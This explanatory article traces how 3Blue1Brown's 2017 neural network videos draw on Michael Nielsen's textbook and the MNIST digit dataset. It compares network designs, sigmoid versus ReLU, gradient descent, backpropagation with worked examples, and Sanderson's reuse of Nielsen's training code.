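# 3Blue1Brown's neural network videos and their debt to Michael Nielsen's book and the MNIST digits

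## The videos, the book and the digit images

3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel about mathematics. Its creator, Grant Sanderson, earned a mathematics degree at Stanford in 2015, made calculus lessons for Khan Academy for a year, and draws most of the channel's pictures with an animation program he wrote. In the autumn of 2017 he published four videos on neural networks, the family of computer programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a long calculation with thousands of adjustable numbers in it. The programmer supplies examples instead of rules, and the computer adjusts the numbers until the results come out right. Sanderson explained this with one small network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a guess at which digit it is.

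According to the *Neural Networks* lesson index on 3Blue1Brown's website, "But what is a Neural Network?" appeared on 5 October 2017 and "Gradient descent, how neural networks learn" on 16 October. "What is backpropagation really doing?" and "Backpropagation calculus" both followed on 3 November.

The chapter numbers differ between YouTube and the website, which can confuse people who use both. YouTube has four chapters, one per video. The website has five, because the written version moves Sanderson's look inside the trained network from the second lesson to a separate chapter, "Analyzing our neural network", also dated 16 October. The first backpropagation lesson is therefore chapter 3 on YouTube and chapter 4 on the website. Chapter 5 on the website is "Backpropagation calculus", but when Sanderson returned to the subject in April 2024 with a video on GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT,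 he followed the YouTube numbering and put "chapter 5" in its title.

### Nielsen's book

In the first lesson, Sanderson refers viewers who want more depth to Michael Nielsen's free online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Nielsen is an Australian-American physicist who wrote a widely used textbook on quantum computing with Isaac Chuang and later turned to open science and new research tools. He worked on the neural networks book between 2011 and 2015 and published it one chapter at a time on its own website.

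Nielsen (2013) announced the first chapter of his book in a blog post, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, on 25 November 2013 and asked readers to support a crowdfunding campaign that offered early drafts of later chapters. On 14 April 2014, Nielsen (2014) announced in *How the backpropagation algorithm works* that the second chapter, on backpropagation, was ready. A copy of the first announcement, *neural networks and deep learning first chapter goes live*, includes a comment from a reader asking when the book would be finished. Nielsen replied that it should be complete sometime in 2014, then mentioned a popular physics author who bet in the 1970s that he could finish a draft in a few months and whose book came out in the 1990s. Nielsen finished his book in 2015, with six chapters and an appendix.

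Unusually for a textbook, Nielsen's book teaches the principles of the field through a single problem, the recognition of handwritten digits. In the preface, *What this book is about*, he proposes to solve it with a short Python program and improve the program "through many iterations". The version in the first chapter is complete in 74 lines, short enough for another teacher to take over whole. It uses no ready-made neural network library and gets more than 96 percent of the digits right, which later chapters raise to above 99 percent. Nielsen warns that the book is not for readers who mainly want to learn a particular library, because the principles will outlast any library. He asks for some programming experience and, in most chapters, no more than elementary algebra, though the chapter on backpropagation needs some multivariable calculus and linear algebra.

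The book is no longer online. On 27 November 2026 Nielsen replaced it with a signed note, and he deleted the code from GitHub at almost the same time, according to *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years* (Winer, 2026). In the note, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Nielsen, 2026), he says that when he wrote the book he expected human-level AI to be many decades away. He now believes that the companies building the most advanced systems are knowingly endangering humanity, and he does not want to help train people for that work.

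Nielsen has since withdrawn the book that Sanderson recommended, but readers can still redo the exercise. He had published the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share it, with credit, for non-commercial purposes. On the morning after the takedown, Winer counted 7,118 copies of the code repository held by other users.

### Why both begin with digits

Sanderson and Nielsen both open by observing that people read handwritten digits without effort but find it extremely hard to write down how they do it. In his first chapter, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, Nielsen takes the scrawled sequence 504192 and tries the kind of rule a programmer might start with, that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Anyone who tries to make the rule exact soon runs into many exceptions and special cases. In the written version of the first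 video, 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, Sanderson shows several different handwritten threes and remarks that the task turns from trivial to daunting as soon as someone has to program it.

Nielsen and Sanderson give different reasons for choosing digits. Nielsen says digits hit "a sweet spot" because recognising them is difficult but doesn't require a very complicated solution or enormous computing power. He also wanted a problem he could return to as his techniques grew more advanced. Sanderson mostly cites custom. Digits are the classic introduction to the subject, he writes, and "I'm happy to stick with the status quo here". In the second lesson, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, he calls the task the "hello world" of neural networks, after the tiny program that beginners traditionally write first in a new language. He also gives a practical reason,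 similar to Nielsen's, that a network for this task is simple enough for a newcomer to understand completely and to train on an ordinary computer.

Sanderson's remark about the status quo also limits what the shared example can show. Digits were widely used long before either man chose them, and a series like Sanderson's might well have started with them even if Nielsen's book had never existed, so evidence of a debt to Nielsen has to come from something more specific.

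The task is to recognize single digits, which is narrower than reading handwriting in general. Nielsen distinguishes splitting a line of writing into digits from classifying each digit. He deals only with classification, arguing that splitting is not so hard once a good classifier of single digits exists. Sanderson's network also takes one digit at a time.

### Neurons, weights and biases

The program consists of neurons arranged in layers. Sanderson first describes a neuron as just "a thing that holds a number". In this network the number, called the neuron's activation, lies between 0 and 1. The first layer, the input layer, has one neuron for each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and each neuron's activation is the brightness of its pixel. The last layer, the output layer, has ten neurons, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the one with the highest activation gives the network's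 answer. Any layer in between is called a hidden layer, which means only that it is neither input nor output. Nielsen admits that he once suspected the word "hidden" had some deep philosophical meaning.

(A reader who compares the two accounts will notice that Nielsen's pixels run from 0 for white to 1 for black, and Sanderson's from 0 for black to 1 for white. There is no disagreement. Nielsen prints dark digits on a white page and Sanderson draws white digits on a black screen, so in both cases the strokes have the high numbers.)

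After the input layer, each activation depends on the activations in the layer before. Every connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the earlier neuron affects the later one and in which direction. To find a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more number that belongs to the neuron itself, the bias:

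$$z = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

Here the $a$'s are the incoming activations, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is the bias. The sum $z$ can be any number, so a last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.

Nielsen gives the example of a person deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. He uses the simplest kind of neuron, which outputs 1 if $z$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weights, which set how much each piece of evidence counts, are 6 for good weather, 2 for a willing companion and 2 for nearby public transport. The bias, which sets how much evidence is needed, is −5. Good weather alone gives 6 − 5 = 1, so the person goes. A companion and nearby transport in bad weather give 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the person stays at home. With a bias of −3, the same companion and transport give 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the person goes despite the weather.

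For digit recognition, the computer sets these numbers itself. It starts with random ones and adjusts them using training data, which here means images of digits labelled with the correct answers. Success on those images proves little, because the adjustments may work only for them. The programmer therefore keeps back a second set of labelled images, the test data, and uses it after training to see how the network does on digits it wasn't trained on. Nielsen and Sanderson both took their training and test data from MNIST.

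### How MNIST came about

MNIST stands for "Modified NIST", and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the late 1980s the Census Bureau wanted computers to read its handwritten forms, and NIST collected handwriting samples to compare the available systems. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits, and 500 high school students wrote the test digits. Systems that misread fewer than 1 percent of the employees' digits misread around 10 percent of the students'. A bad test score might therefore mean that the program was bad, or only that it had not been trained on students' handwriting.

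Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges solved the problem by mixing the two groups. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed their method in *Cold Case* (2019) from a short published description, some old code and a lot of trial and error. LeCun and his colleagues put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with employees' digits. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, in shades of grey, and placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels with its centre of gravity in the middle. The collection was ready by the summer of 1994. Before releasing it in 1998, they cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because a larger one was annoyingly slow on the computers of the time. The official MNIST still has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

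Visitors to Sanderson's website can draw a digit and have the network classify it. His program has to centre and resize each drawing first, presumably because the network was trained only on neatly centred digits.

Nielsen's chapter is slightly wrong about who wrote the digits. He says that 250 people wrote the training images, half of them Census Bureau employees and half students, and that a different 250 people, split the same way, wrote the test images. Yadav and Bottou traced each image to its writer and found 250 students as well as the employees in the training set alone. In the official test set, students wrote 5,001 images and just 48 employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are so clean that they add little to error rates. Nielsen is right about the more important point, that nobody wrote digits for both sets, so a good test score shows that a network can recognize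 digits in unfamiliar handwriting.

Yadav and Bottou found that the employees' digits appear in the training set in their original order, one writer after another, alternating with the students' digits. About half the images in a short consecutive run are therefore likely to come from a single person. They recommend shuffling the images before use.

Nielsen further divides the official training set into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. The validation images are for choosing settings, such as the size of the adjustments the computer makes. Choosing settings by their test scores would fit the program to the test images and make the final score too high.

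### What an MNIST score is worth

Researchers had collectively been taking that risk for a quarter of a century, as hundreds of publications reported ever better results on the same 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou could measure the effect because their reconstruction also recovered the 50,000 test images that LeCun and his colleagues had left out, which nobody had ever used. A network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons got 1.61 percent of the official test images wrong and 2.02 percent of the recovered ones. For VGG-11, a larger network of a type designed for images, the figures were 0.37 and 0.53 percent. The gaps are small, and for some of the simpler methods they fall within the margin of error, but error rates are consistently higher on the recovered images, so the published scores are slightly too good. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

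MNIST is more or less solved as a research problem. Its makers meant it as a benchmark for comparing methods and were still keeping a leaderboard in February 1999. Hardt and Recht report in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that researchers now widely consider it too easy and that people can read essentially all of its digits. The lowest error rate in the usual listings is 0.09 percent, or nine images out of 10,000, achieved by combining three networks. Since 2017, researchers who want something harder in the same format have been able to use Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

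MNIST's easiness is an advantage for teaching. Even a plain linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, gets about 88 percent of the test digits right, so a beginner's first program is likely to work well enough to be encouraging. Reaching 99 percent takes several more ideas, which Nielsen could introduce one at a time.

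## The digit classifier in the book and in the videos

Nielsen and Sanderson both use 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of an image, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. They chose different designs for the hidden layers.

In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, Nielsen uses one hidden layer. He draws it with 15 neurons, trains it with 30 and then tries 100. He warns that designing hidden layers is something of an art that can't be reduced to a few rules of thumb. Sanderson uses two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. On 3Blue1Brown's website, he admits that this choice is fairly arbitrary. He chose two layers to suit the explanation he had in mind, and 16 neurons because they fitted nicely on the screen. Nielsen calls a network "deep" if it has at least two hidden layers, which includes Sanderson's network but not Nielsen's first one.

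In both designs each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the layer sizes fix the number of weights and biases.

| | Sanderson (784-16-16-10) | Nielsen (784-30-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the pixels | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 784 × 30 = 23,520 |
| Weights between hidden layers | 16 × 16 = 256 | none |
| Weights to the outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 30 × 10 = 300 |
| All weights | 12,960 | 23,820 |
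| Biases | 16 + 16 + 10 = 42 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Total | 13,002 | 23,860 |

Sanderson's network has an extra layer but only a little over half as many adjustable numbers, because nearly all of them belong to the connections from the pixels. His second hidden layer adds just 272. Nielsen's version with 100 hidden neurons has 79,510 adjustable numbers. In the description under the first video, 3Blue1Brown says that Nielsen's book "covers the same example". The task and the images are the same, but Sanderson chose the dimensions of the network himself.

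### From one neuron to a whole layer

To squeeze a neuron's sum $z$ into the range from 0 to 1, both men use the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The result is exactly 0.5 when $z = 0$, close to 1 when $z$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $z$ is very negative.

Sanderson's example is a neuron that should light up when the image has a short edge in one particular place. Suppose the edge is a horizontal strip of six pixels, each with a weight of 2. The six pixels above the strip and the six below it have weights of −1, and the other 766 pixels have weights of 0. The bias is −10, the figure Sanderson uses. If the strip is white and everything around it is black, then

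$$z = 6 \times 2 - 10 = 2, \qquad \sigma(2) \approx 0.88$$

and the neuron is strongly active. If a white blob covers all 18 pixels, the sum is 12 − 12 − 10 = −10 and the activation is about 0.00005. The negative weights make the difference here, since without them the neuron would respond to the blob exactly as it does to the strip. The bias matters too. With a bias of 0, a completely black image would give $z = 0$ and an activation of 0.5, so the neuron would be half on with nothing to detect.

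Writing out such a sum for every neuron would be tedious, so Nielsen and Sanderson both compress a whole layer into one line:

$$a' = \sigma(Wa + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations in one layer and $a'$ is the list in the next. $W$ is a matrix, or table, of weights with one row for each neuron in the next layer, and $b$ is the list of those neurons' biases. For Sanderson's first hidden layer, $W$ has 16 rows and 784 columns. Multiplying it by the 784 pixel values gives 16 weighted sums, one per neuron. The computer adds each neuron's bias to its sum and applies the sigmoid to each result. It does the same with a 16 by 16 matrix for the second hidden layer and a 10 by 16 matrix for the outputs. Nielsen's network needs only two such steps.

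Nielsen admits that his labels for the weights look backwards. He writes $w_{jk}$ for the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$, with the destination first, because that order lets the matrix multiply the activations directly. The formula in Sanderson's video has a small mistake, which 3Blue1Brown corrects in the description. The last bias on screen has the wrong index, since there must be as many biases as neurons in the next layer, whatever the size of the previous layer.

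The shared formula is weak evidence of a debt. In the first video, transcribed in Coconote's *Understanding Neural Networks and Their Learning Process*, Sanderson introduces it as the notation viewers will see if they read more about neural networks.

### Two routes to the sigmoid

Nielsen takes longer to reach the sigmoid. He starts with the perceptron, the on-off neuron of his cheese festival example, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s. He then gives another perceptron two inputs, each with a weight of −2, and a bias of 3. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, because −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, and 1 in every other case. An electronic part called a NAND gate behaves the same way, and engineers can build any computation from NAND gates. Networks of perceptrons can therefore compute anything a computer can. Nielsen finds this reassuring but disappointing, since it makes perceptrons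 look like just another kind of logic gate.

Perceptrons would be more interesting if they could learn, but they are awkward to train. Suppose a network mistakes a 9 for an 8. The programmer would like to adjust the weights a little so that the answer moves a little towards 9, and then repeat. But if a perceptron's sum goes from −0.01 to 0.01, its output jumps from 0 to 1, which can change the behaviour of the rest of the network, including its answers for images it had been getting right. The same change moves a sigmoid neuron's output only from 0.4975 to 0.5025.

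Nielsen puts this in terms of calculus. For small changes in the weights and bias,

$$\Delta \text{output} \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial w_j}\,\Delta w_j + \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial b}\,\Delta b$$

Each fraction is the rate at which the output changes with one weight or the bias. The formula multiplies each small change by its rate and adds the results. In the edge example, where $z = 2$, the rate for the bias is about 0.105. Raising the bias by 0.1 should raise the activation by about 0.0105, and the actual rise is 0.0101. Because such predictions are nearly right, a computer can work out which way to adjust each weight and bias.

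Nielsen adds that the smooth shape matters much more than the exact formula. He uses the sigmoid because it is common and because exponentials make the later algebra simpler. Its slope, for instance, is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$.

Sanderson introduces the sigmoid more quickly than Nielsen does. His neurons hold numbers between 0 and 1, so he needs a function that keeps the weighted sum in that range, which he calls "squishification". This explanation is easy to remember but incomplete, because a perceptron's output is always 0 or 1 and so also stays in the range. In his second video, on gradient descent, Sanderson explains that training takes small steps downhill on a measure of the network's errors, and that this measure has to change smoothly. Artificial neurons therefore have a continuous range of activations instead of being simply on or off.

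This is essentially Nielsen's argument, moved to where viewers need it. Nielsen wants readers to understand why the neuron has its shape before they use it, while Sanderson covers structure in the first video and leaves learning for the next. Sanderson's order is easier for beginners, though someone who watches only the first video won't learn why an on-off neuron wouldn't work.

### The objection to sigmoids

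Sanderson ends the first video with a conversation that undercuts his choice of function. His guest is Lisha Li, who wrote her doctorate on the theory of deep learning and was then working at Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that helped pay for the video. Sanderson suggests that few modern networks still use sigmoids and that they are "kind of old school". Li agrees and says that ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, seems much easier to train. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged:

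$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

In Coconote's transcript, Li gives a mostly practical reason for using ReLU instead of sigmoids. Networks with sigmoids were hard to train, and when people tried ReLU, it happened to work very well in very deep networks.

The written lesson on 3Blue1Brown's website credits Li with a fuller explanation. The sigmoid is almost flat when $z$ is far from zero, so changing a weight there has hardly any effect, and the computer gets little guidance about what to change. The slope is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.000045 at $z = 10$, more than 5,000 times smaller. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive $z$. The website's claim that adjusting the weights of a ReLU neuron always gives useful feedback is too strong, because when $z$ is negative the output is 0 and small changes to the weights have no effect.

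Nielsen had already tried ReLU in the last chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, where he substitutes it for the sigmoids in a larger digit network and gets a modest improvement. He changed other training settings in the same run, so that result alone doesn't show how much ReLU helped, but he reports that ReLU consistently did better across all his experiments. He is more cautious about the reason. He writes that the flatness argument is fine as far as it goes, but is "more of a just-so story" than a detailed justification. Li's remark in the video, that people tried it and it worked, is closer to Nielsen's view than the website's explanation is.

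The university course text *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* dates the use of sigmoids to 1986 and the move to ReLU to about 2011, so Sanderson was teaching an outdated function in 2017 and knew it. Nielsen's first program also uses sigmoids. That fits the idea that Sanderson built his lesson around Nielsen's program, but it isn't strong evidence, since the sigmoid also suits his picture of neurons that are more or less lit up. (Some such function is necessary in any case, because without one the layers would collapse into a single linear calculation.)

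### Edges, loops and faces

To explain why hidden neurons should help, Nielsen first asks why the network has ten output neurons. Ten seem wasteful, because four neurons that are each on or off can form $2^4 = 16$ patterns, more than enough for ten digits. Nielsen says that anyone who tries both designs will find that ten outputs work better, and he looks for a reason.

Nielsen supposes that four hidden neurons each detect one piece of a 0, such as a curved stroke in one part of the image. A hidden neuron can do this by giving large weights to the pixels where its piece should be. If all four are active, the digit is probably a 0, and the output neuron for 0 only has to combine their signals. With four output neurons instead of one per digit, each would have to compute one bit of the answer in binary. One of them would have to separate odd digits from even ones, and no stroke or loop marks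 a digit as odd.

At the end of the chapter, Nielsen extends the idea to several layers, using faces instead of digits. To decide whether a picture shows a face, a network might check for an eye at the top left, a nose in the middle and a mouth below. The check for an eye breaks down into checks for an eyebrow, eyelashes and an iris. These break down further, until they are simple enough for single neurons connected to the pixels to perform.

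Sanderson applies the layered version to digits, an explanation that requires two hidden layers. A 9 is a loop above and a line on the right, an 8 is two loops, and a 4 is three lines. He hopes that each neuron in the second hidden layer will respond to one such piece, whatever its exact position within its part of the image. As he says, the network still has to recognise a loop. Loops and long lines both consist of short edges, so he hopes that the first hidden layer will detect the edges. An image of a 9 might activate eight or ten edge neurons, which activate the neurons for an upper loop and a long vertical line, which activate the output for 9.

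This explanation was common in the field, so it may not be Nielsen's face example adapted to digits, even though he describes a network that goes from edges to simple shapes in a later chapter. A DeepLearning.AI course lecture, *why deep representations*, also describes early layers that find edges and later ones that detect faces, and compares them with the brain.

The similar openings, about effortless reading and rules that are hard to write, are no better as evidence. Both men credit the visual cortex for the ease of reading. Nielsen says its first area alone has 140 million neurons in each half of the brain. Sanderson points out that two different 3s stimulate quite different cells in the eye, yet we recognize them as the same number. The closest match is in their descriptions of a 9, which has a loop and a stroke in Nielsen's failed rule and a loop and a line in the features Sanderson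 hopes a network will learn. Two people could easily describe a 9 that way independently, so the likeness alone doesn't show borrowing.

### What the trained network did

In 3Blue1Brown's first video, Sanderson said that whether the network really worked through edges and loops was a separate question, which he checked in the second. The 784 weights leading to a neuron in the first hidden layer form a 28 by 28 picture, in which an edge detector would appear as a small strip with contrasting borders. The pictures from the trained network looked almost random, with some loose patterns in the middle. Sanderson's answer to whether the network was picking up edges was "Well, for this one at least, not at all." Yet the network classified about 96 percent of new digits correctly.

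He then gave the network an image of random noise, and its output for 5 was as high as it would be for a real 5. The ten outputs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they could all have stayed near 0, or they could have been roughly equal. One image can't show how often noise produces a high output, but it does show that a high output doesn't guarantee that the image contains a digit.

Sanderson blames much of this on the training. The network was trained only on clear digits centered in a small frame, and the training never rewarded uncertain answers, because the target for every image was 1 for the correct output and 0 for the other nine. The written version, 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, adds that nothing in the training uses information about which pixels are next to each other. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would make the digits unreadable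 to a person, but the network would be just as likely to learn them. There was therefore little reason to expect neat edges.

Nielsen raises the same problem in the last chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, where he calls it strange to classify images with a network that treats near and distant pixels alike. His remedy is a convolutional network, in which each hidden neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, 5 by 5 pixels in his example, and neurons across the image share the same weights. Each shared detector needs 25 weights and one bias, so 20 detectors need 520 numbers, compared with 23,550 for the hidden layer of his 30-neuron network. The trained detectors had clear light and dark regions, so they had learned something about the arrangement of pixels. But Nielsen still found it difficult to say what they were detecting, and they weren't the tidy parts that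 both men had used in their explanations.

Sanderson expects viewers to ask why he introduced the network with a story about edges when it doesn't work that way. He answers that the network is a starting point, 1980s and 1990s technology that people need to understand before they can follow newer designs. This is a fair defence of using the network as a first example, but a less convincing defence of the edge story. Despite his brief warning, people who watch only the first video might well think the program reads digits that way.

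Nielsen is more cautious from the start. Right after describing how hidden neurons might detect four pieces of a 0, he writes that "this is all just a heuristic", meaning a rough guide for designing networks, and that nothing forces the hidden neurons to detect simple shapes. He adds that a clever learning method might find weights that make four outputs work. He also says the face network isn't meant to be realistic. He doesn't look at his trained network's weights in that chapter to see what its hidden neurons had learned, but Sanderson did, and showed viewers that his own explanation had failed.

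## Training the network with Nielsen's code

The clearest evidence of Sanderson's debt to Nielsen is in the code for the videos. Sanderson publishes Manim, the program that draws his animations, on GitHub. 3b1b's *Manim* (2017) is a copy of the repository from 28 September 2017, a week before the first video came out. It has a folder named "nn" and a change from 26 September labeled "Beginning nn project". One file in that folder, manim's *network.py*, is Nielsen's training program with additions.

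Sanderson kept the file name, Nielsen's functions and nearly all of the explanatory text. The note at the top still reads "I have focused on making the code simple", where "I" is Nielsen. Further down, a comment compares the layer numbering with "the notation in Chapter 2 of the book", meaning Nielsen's book.

Sanderson also copied the file that loads the images. manim's *mnist_loader* has the same comments as Nielsen's, including the misspelling "ndarry" for "ndarray". These are stronger evidence of copying than the digits, sigmoids or story about edges, which two teachers might choose independently. The file reads the digits from a folder on Sanderson's computer called "neural-networks-and-deep-learning", the name of Nielsen's GitHub repository, so Sanderson evidently downloaded his MNIST images from there. He didn't hide the reuse, since 3Blue1Brown tells viewers under the second video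 that the book explains the code behind the example.

### What Sanderson added

Sanderson set the layer sizes to those of the network in the videos. He added ReLU as an option but kept the sigmoid as the default. He probably added ReLU after setting the layer sizes, because one version of manim's *network.py* has the two layers of 16 neurons but only the sigmoid. He also seems to have tried networks with a single hidden layer, like Nielsen's. The file has a disabled line for a hidden layer of 36 neurons, and another version of manim's *network.py* has one for 80.

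Several additions help with making pictures. Sanderson can save the trained weights and biases and load them later without repeating the training. Nielsen's program returns only the ten outputs for an image, while Sanderson's can return the activations of every layer, which an animator needs to light up the hidden neurons. Another function collects ten sample images of each digit.

The most elaborate addition searches for an image that strongly activates chosen neurons. It starts with random pixels, calculates how each pixel affects those neurons, changes all the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeats this up to 100 times. Unlike training, this search changes the image rather than the weights.

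By default, Sanderson's function for training and saving a network runs for 30 epochs, or full passes through the training images. It uses mini-batches of 10, adjusting the network after every 10 random images. The learning rate, which scales the adjustments, is 3.0. Nielsen used the same three settings for the first run in his book. Sanderson could have overridden these three defaults, so he may have trained the network in the videos with different settings.

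### A random start and a measure of error

Both programs start by giving every weight and bias a random value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first outputs are meaningless and can be hard to correct. For an image with 100 fully bright pixels and the rest black, a hidden neuron adds up 100 random weights and a random bias. The sum is typically about $\sqrt{101} \approx 10$ away from zero, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, Nielsen says this way of choosing the initial values will do for now and promises better ones in later chapters.

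To improve the network, the programmer needs a cost, a single number that measures how wrong it is. Nielsen squares the difference between each output and its target (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the others), adds up the squares, and takes half the average over all $n$ training images:

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a \rVert^2$$

For each image $x$, $y(x)$ is the list of ten targets and $a$ is the list of ten outputs. Sanderson uses the same formula without the factor of $1/2$. If all ten outputs are 0.5, each differs from its target by 0.5, so the cost for that image is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$ by Sanderson's formula and 1.25 by Nielsen's.

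Nielsen trains the network to reduce a cost based on squared differences, rather than directly to get more digits right, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change the number of correct answers. That number therefore doesn't show which way to adjust the weight, whereas the cost does because it changes smoothly.

### The ball in the valley

Nielsen and Sanderson both ask their audience to picture a ball rolling downhill. The ball's position stands for the current weights and biases, and its height stands for the cost. With only two adjustable numbers, the cost forms a landscape of hills and valleys. The calculation is the same with 13,002 numbers, though nobody can picture that landscape.

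The gradient, written $\nabla C$, is the list of rates at which the cost changes with each adjustable number. Nielsen uses it to predict the effect of a small move $\Delta v$:

$$\Delta C \approx \nabla C \cdot \Delta v$$

If the move is $\Delta v = -\eta \nabla C$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the predicted change in cost is $-\eta \lVert \nabla C \rVert^2$. A square can't be negative, so the move is never predicted to raise the cost. Among small moves of a given length, this one also lowers the cost the most. Repeating this move is called gradient descent.

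The prediction holds only for small moves. If $\eta$ is too large, the ball can jump across the valley and land higher on the other side, and if $\eta$ is too small, training is very slow. Even with a good learning rate, the ball may settle in a valley that isn't the deepest. Nielsen adds that his rule, which "just says 'go down, right now'", leaves out the momentum that can briefly carry a real ball uphill.

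3Blue1Brown also explains the gradient without a landscape, as a list of 13,002 instructions. The sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower a particular weight or bias, and its size shows how much that change matters. If one entry is 3.2 and another is 0.1, the cost is 32 times as sensitive to the first weight or bias as to the second.

### Shuffling and mini-batches

The exact gradient depends on all the training images, so calculating it for every step would be very slow. Nielsen's program shuffles the images at the start of each epoch, divides them into mini-batches of 10, and takes one step for each mini-batch using only those 10 images. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means random. With 50,000 training images, one epoch takes 5,000 steps, and 30 epochs take 150,000. The shuffle also breaks up the long runs of digits by a single writer that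 Yadav and Bottou found in MNIST.

Nielsen compares a mini-batch to an opinion poll, which is less exact than an election but far cheaper. In the website version that Josh Pullen adapted from the video, Sanderson compares the method to a drunk man stumbling quickly down a hill instead of a careful man taking slow, deliberate steps. In *What is backpropagation really doing?*, Sanderson and Pullen (2017) suggest "say, 100" images per mini-batch, whereas Sanderson's code uses 10. With 100, an epoch would have only 500 updates, each based on a better estimate of the gradient.

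### Backpropagation

Backpropagation finds the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass per image. Nudging each weight and bias in turn and measuring how the cost changes would also give the gradient, but it would mean running every image through Sanderson's network another 13,002 times.

On the way forwards, the program stores every neuron's sum $z$ and activation $a$. Then, for each output neuron, it calculates

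$$\delta = (a - y)\,\sigma'(z)$$

where $\sigma'(z)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. This $\delta$ is the rate at which the cost of the image changes with the neuron's sum. The bias is simply one term in the sum, so its rate is also $\delta$. A weight matters more when the activation it multiplies is large, so its rate is $\delta$ times that activation.

To find the $\delta$ of a neuron in the previous layer, the program multiplies the weight of each of the neuron's forward connections by the $\delta$ at the far end, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the neuron's sigmoid. It repeats this layer by layer, back to the first hidden layer. Nielsen put the comment about "Chapter 2 of the book" in this part of the code to explain that the program numbers the layers from the end, while the book numbers them from the beginning.

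Sanderson explains this in words before he introduces symbols. Suppose the image is a 2 and the output for 2 is only 0.2. The computer can raise it by increasing the bias or the weights, especially those from strongly active neurons. Changing the previous layer's activations would also help. The computer can't set those directly, but it can change the weights and biases that produce them. The other nine outputs should fall, and each calls for different changes to the same activations. These changes often conflict, so the computer adds them all together.

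### One update by hand

A single neuron is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the input be 0.5, the weight 2, the bias −1 and the target 1. The sum is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so the output is 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25, which gives

$$\delta = (0.5 - 1) \times 0.25 = -0.125$$

The gradient is therefore −0.125 for the bias and $0.5 \times (-0.125) = -0.0625$ for the weight. Both are negative, so raising either number lowers the cost. At a learning rate of 3, the new values are

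$$w = 2 + 3 \times 0.0625 = 2.1875, \qquad b = -1 + 3 \times 0.125 = -0.625$$

The new sum is about 0.469 and the output rises to about 0.615. By Nielsen's formula, the cost falls from 0.125 to about 0.074. This fall of 0.051 is close to the 0.059 calculated from the gradient because the step was small. With a mini-batch of 10 images, the program averages the ten gradients and uses the result to update every weight and bias once.

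Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, reach the same terms with the chain rule, which breaks one rate of change into a product of simpler ones. A change in the weight changes the sum, the sum changes the output, and the output changes the cost:

$$\frac{\partial C_0}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial C_0}{\partial a} = a_{\text{in}}\;\sigma'(z)\;2(a - y)$$

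Here $C_0$ is the cost of one image and $a_{\text{in}}$ is the incoming activation. With the numbers above, the result for the weight is $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 2 \times (-0.5) = -0.125$. For the bias, the first factor is 1 and the result is −0.25. Both results are twice Nielsen's.

The 2 comes from differentiating a square, and the factor of ½ in Nielsen's cost cancels it. The 2 makes no practical difference, because Sanderson's formula with a learning rate of 1.5 gives the same update as Nielsen's with 3. But Sanderson's code doesn't use the formula he teaches. In his copy of *network.py*, the function that differentiates the cost still returns $a - y$ without the 2, as Nielsen wrote it.

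The same example extends back one more layer. Suppose the input of 0.5 is the output of an earlier sigmoid neuron. Before the update, the connecting weight is 2 and $\delta$ is −0.125, so Nielsen's cost changes at a rate of −0.25 with respect to the earlier neuron's activation. Multiplying this rate by that neuron's slope, which is also 0.25, gives its own $\delta$ of −0.0625. The program can then update the earlier neuron's bias and weights in the same way.

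### How well the networks did

Nielsen's network with 30 hidden neurons correctly classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test images after one epoch. It peaked at 9,542 in the epoch the program labels 28 and finished at 9,534.

| Network | Learning rate | Test images right |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, 30 hidden neurons | 3 | 95.42% at its peak |
| Nielsen, 100 hidden neurons | 3 | 96.59% |
| Nielsen, 100 hidden neurons | 0.001 | 21.42% after 30 epochs |
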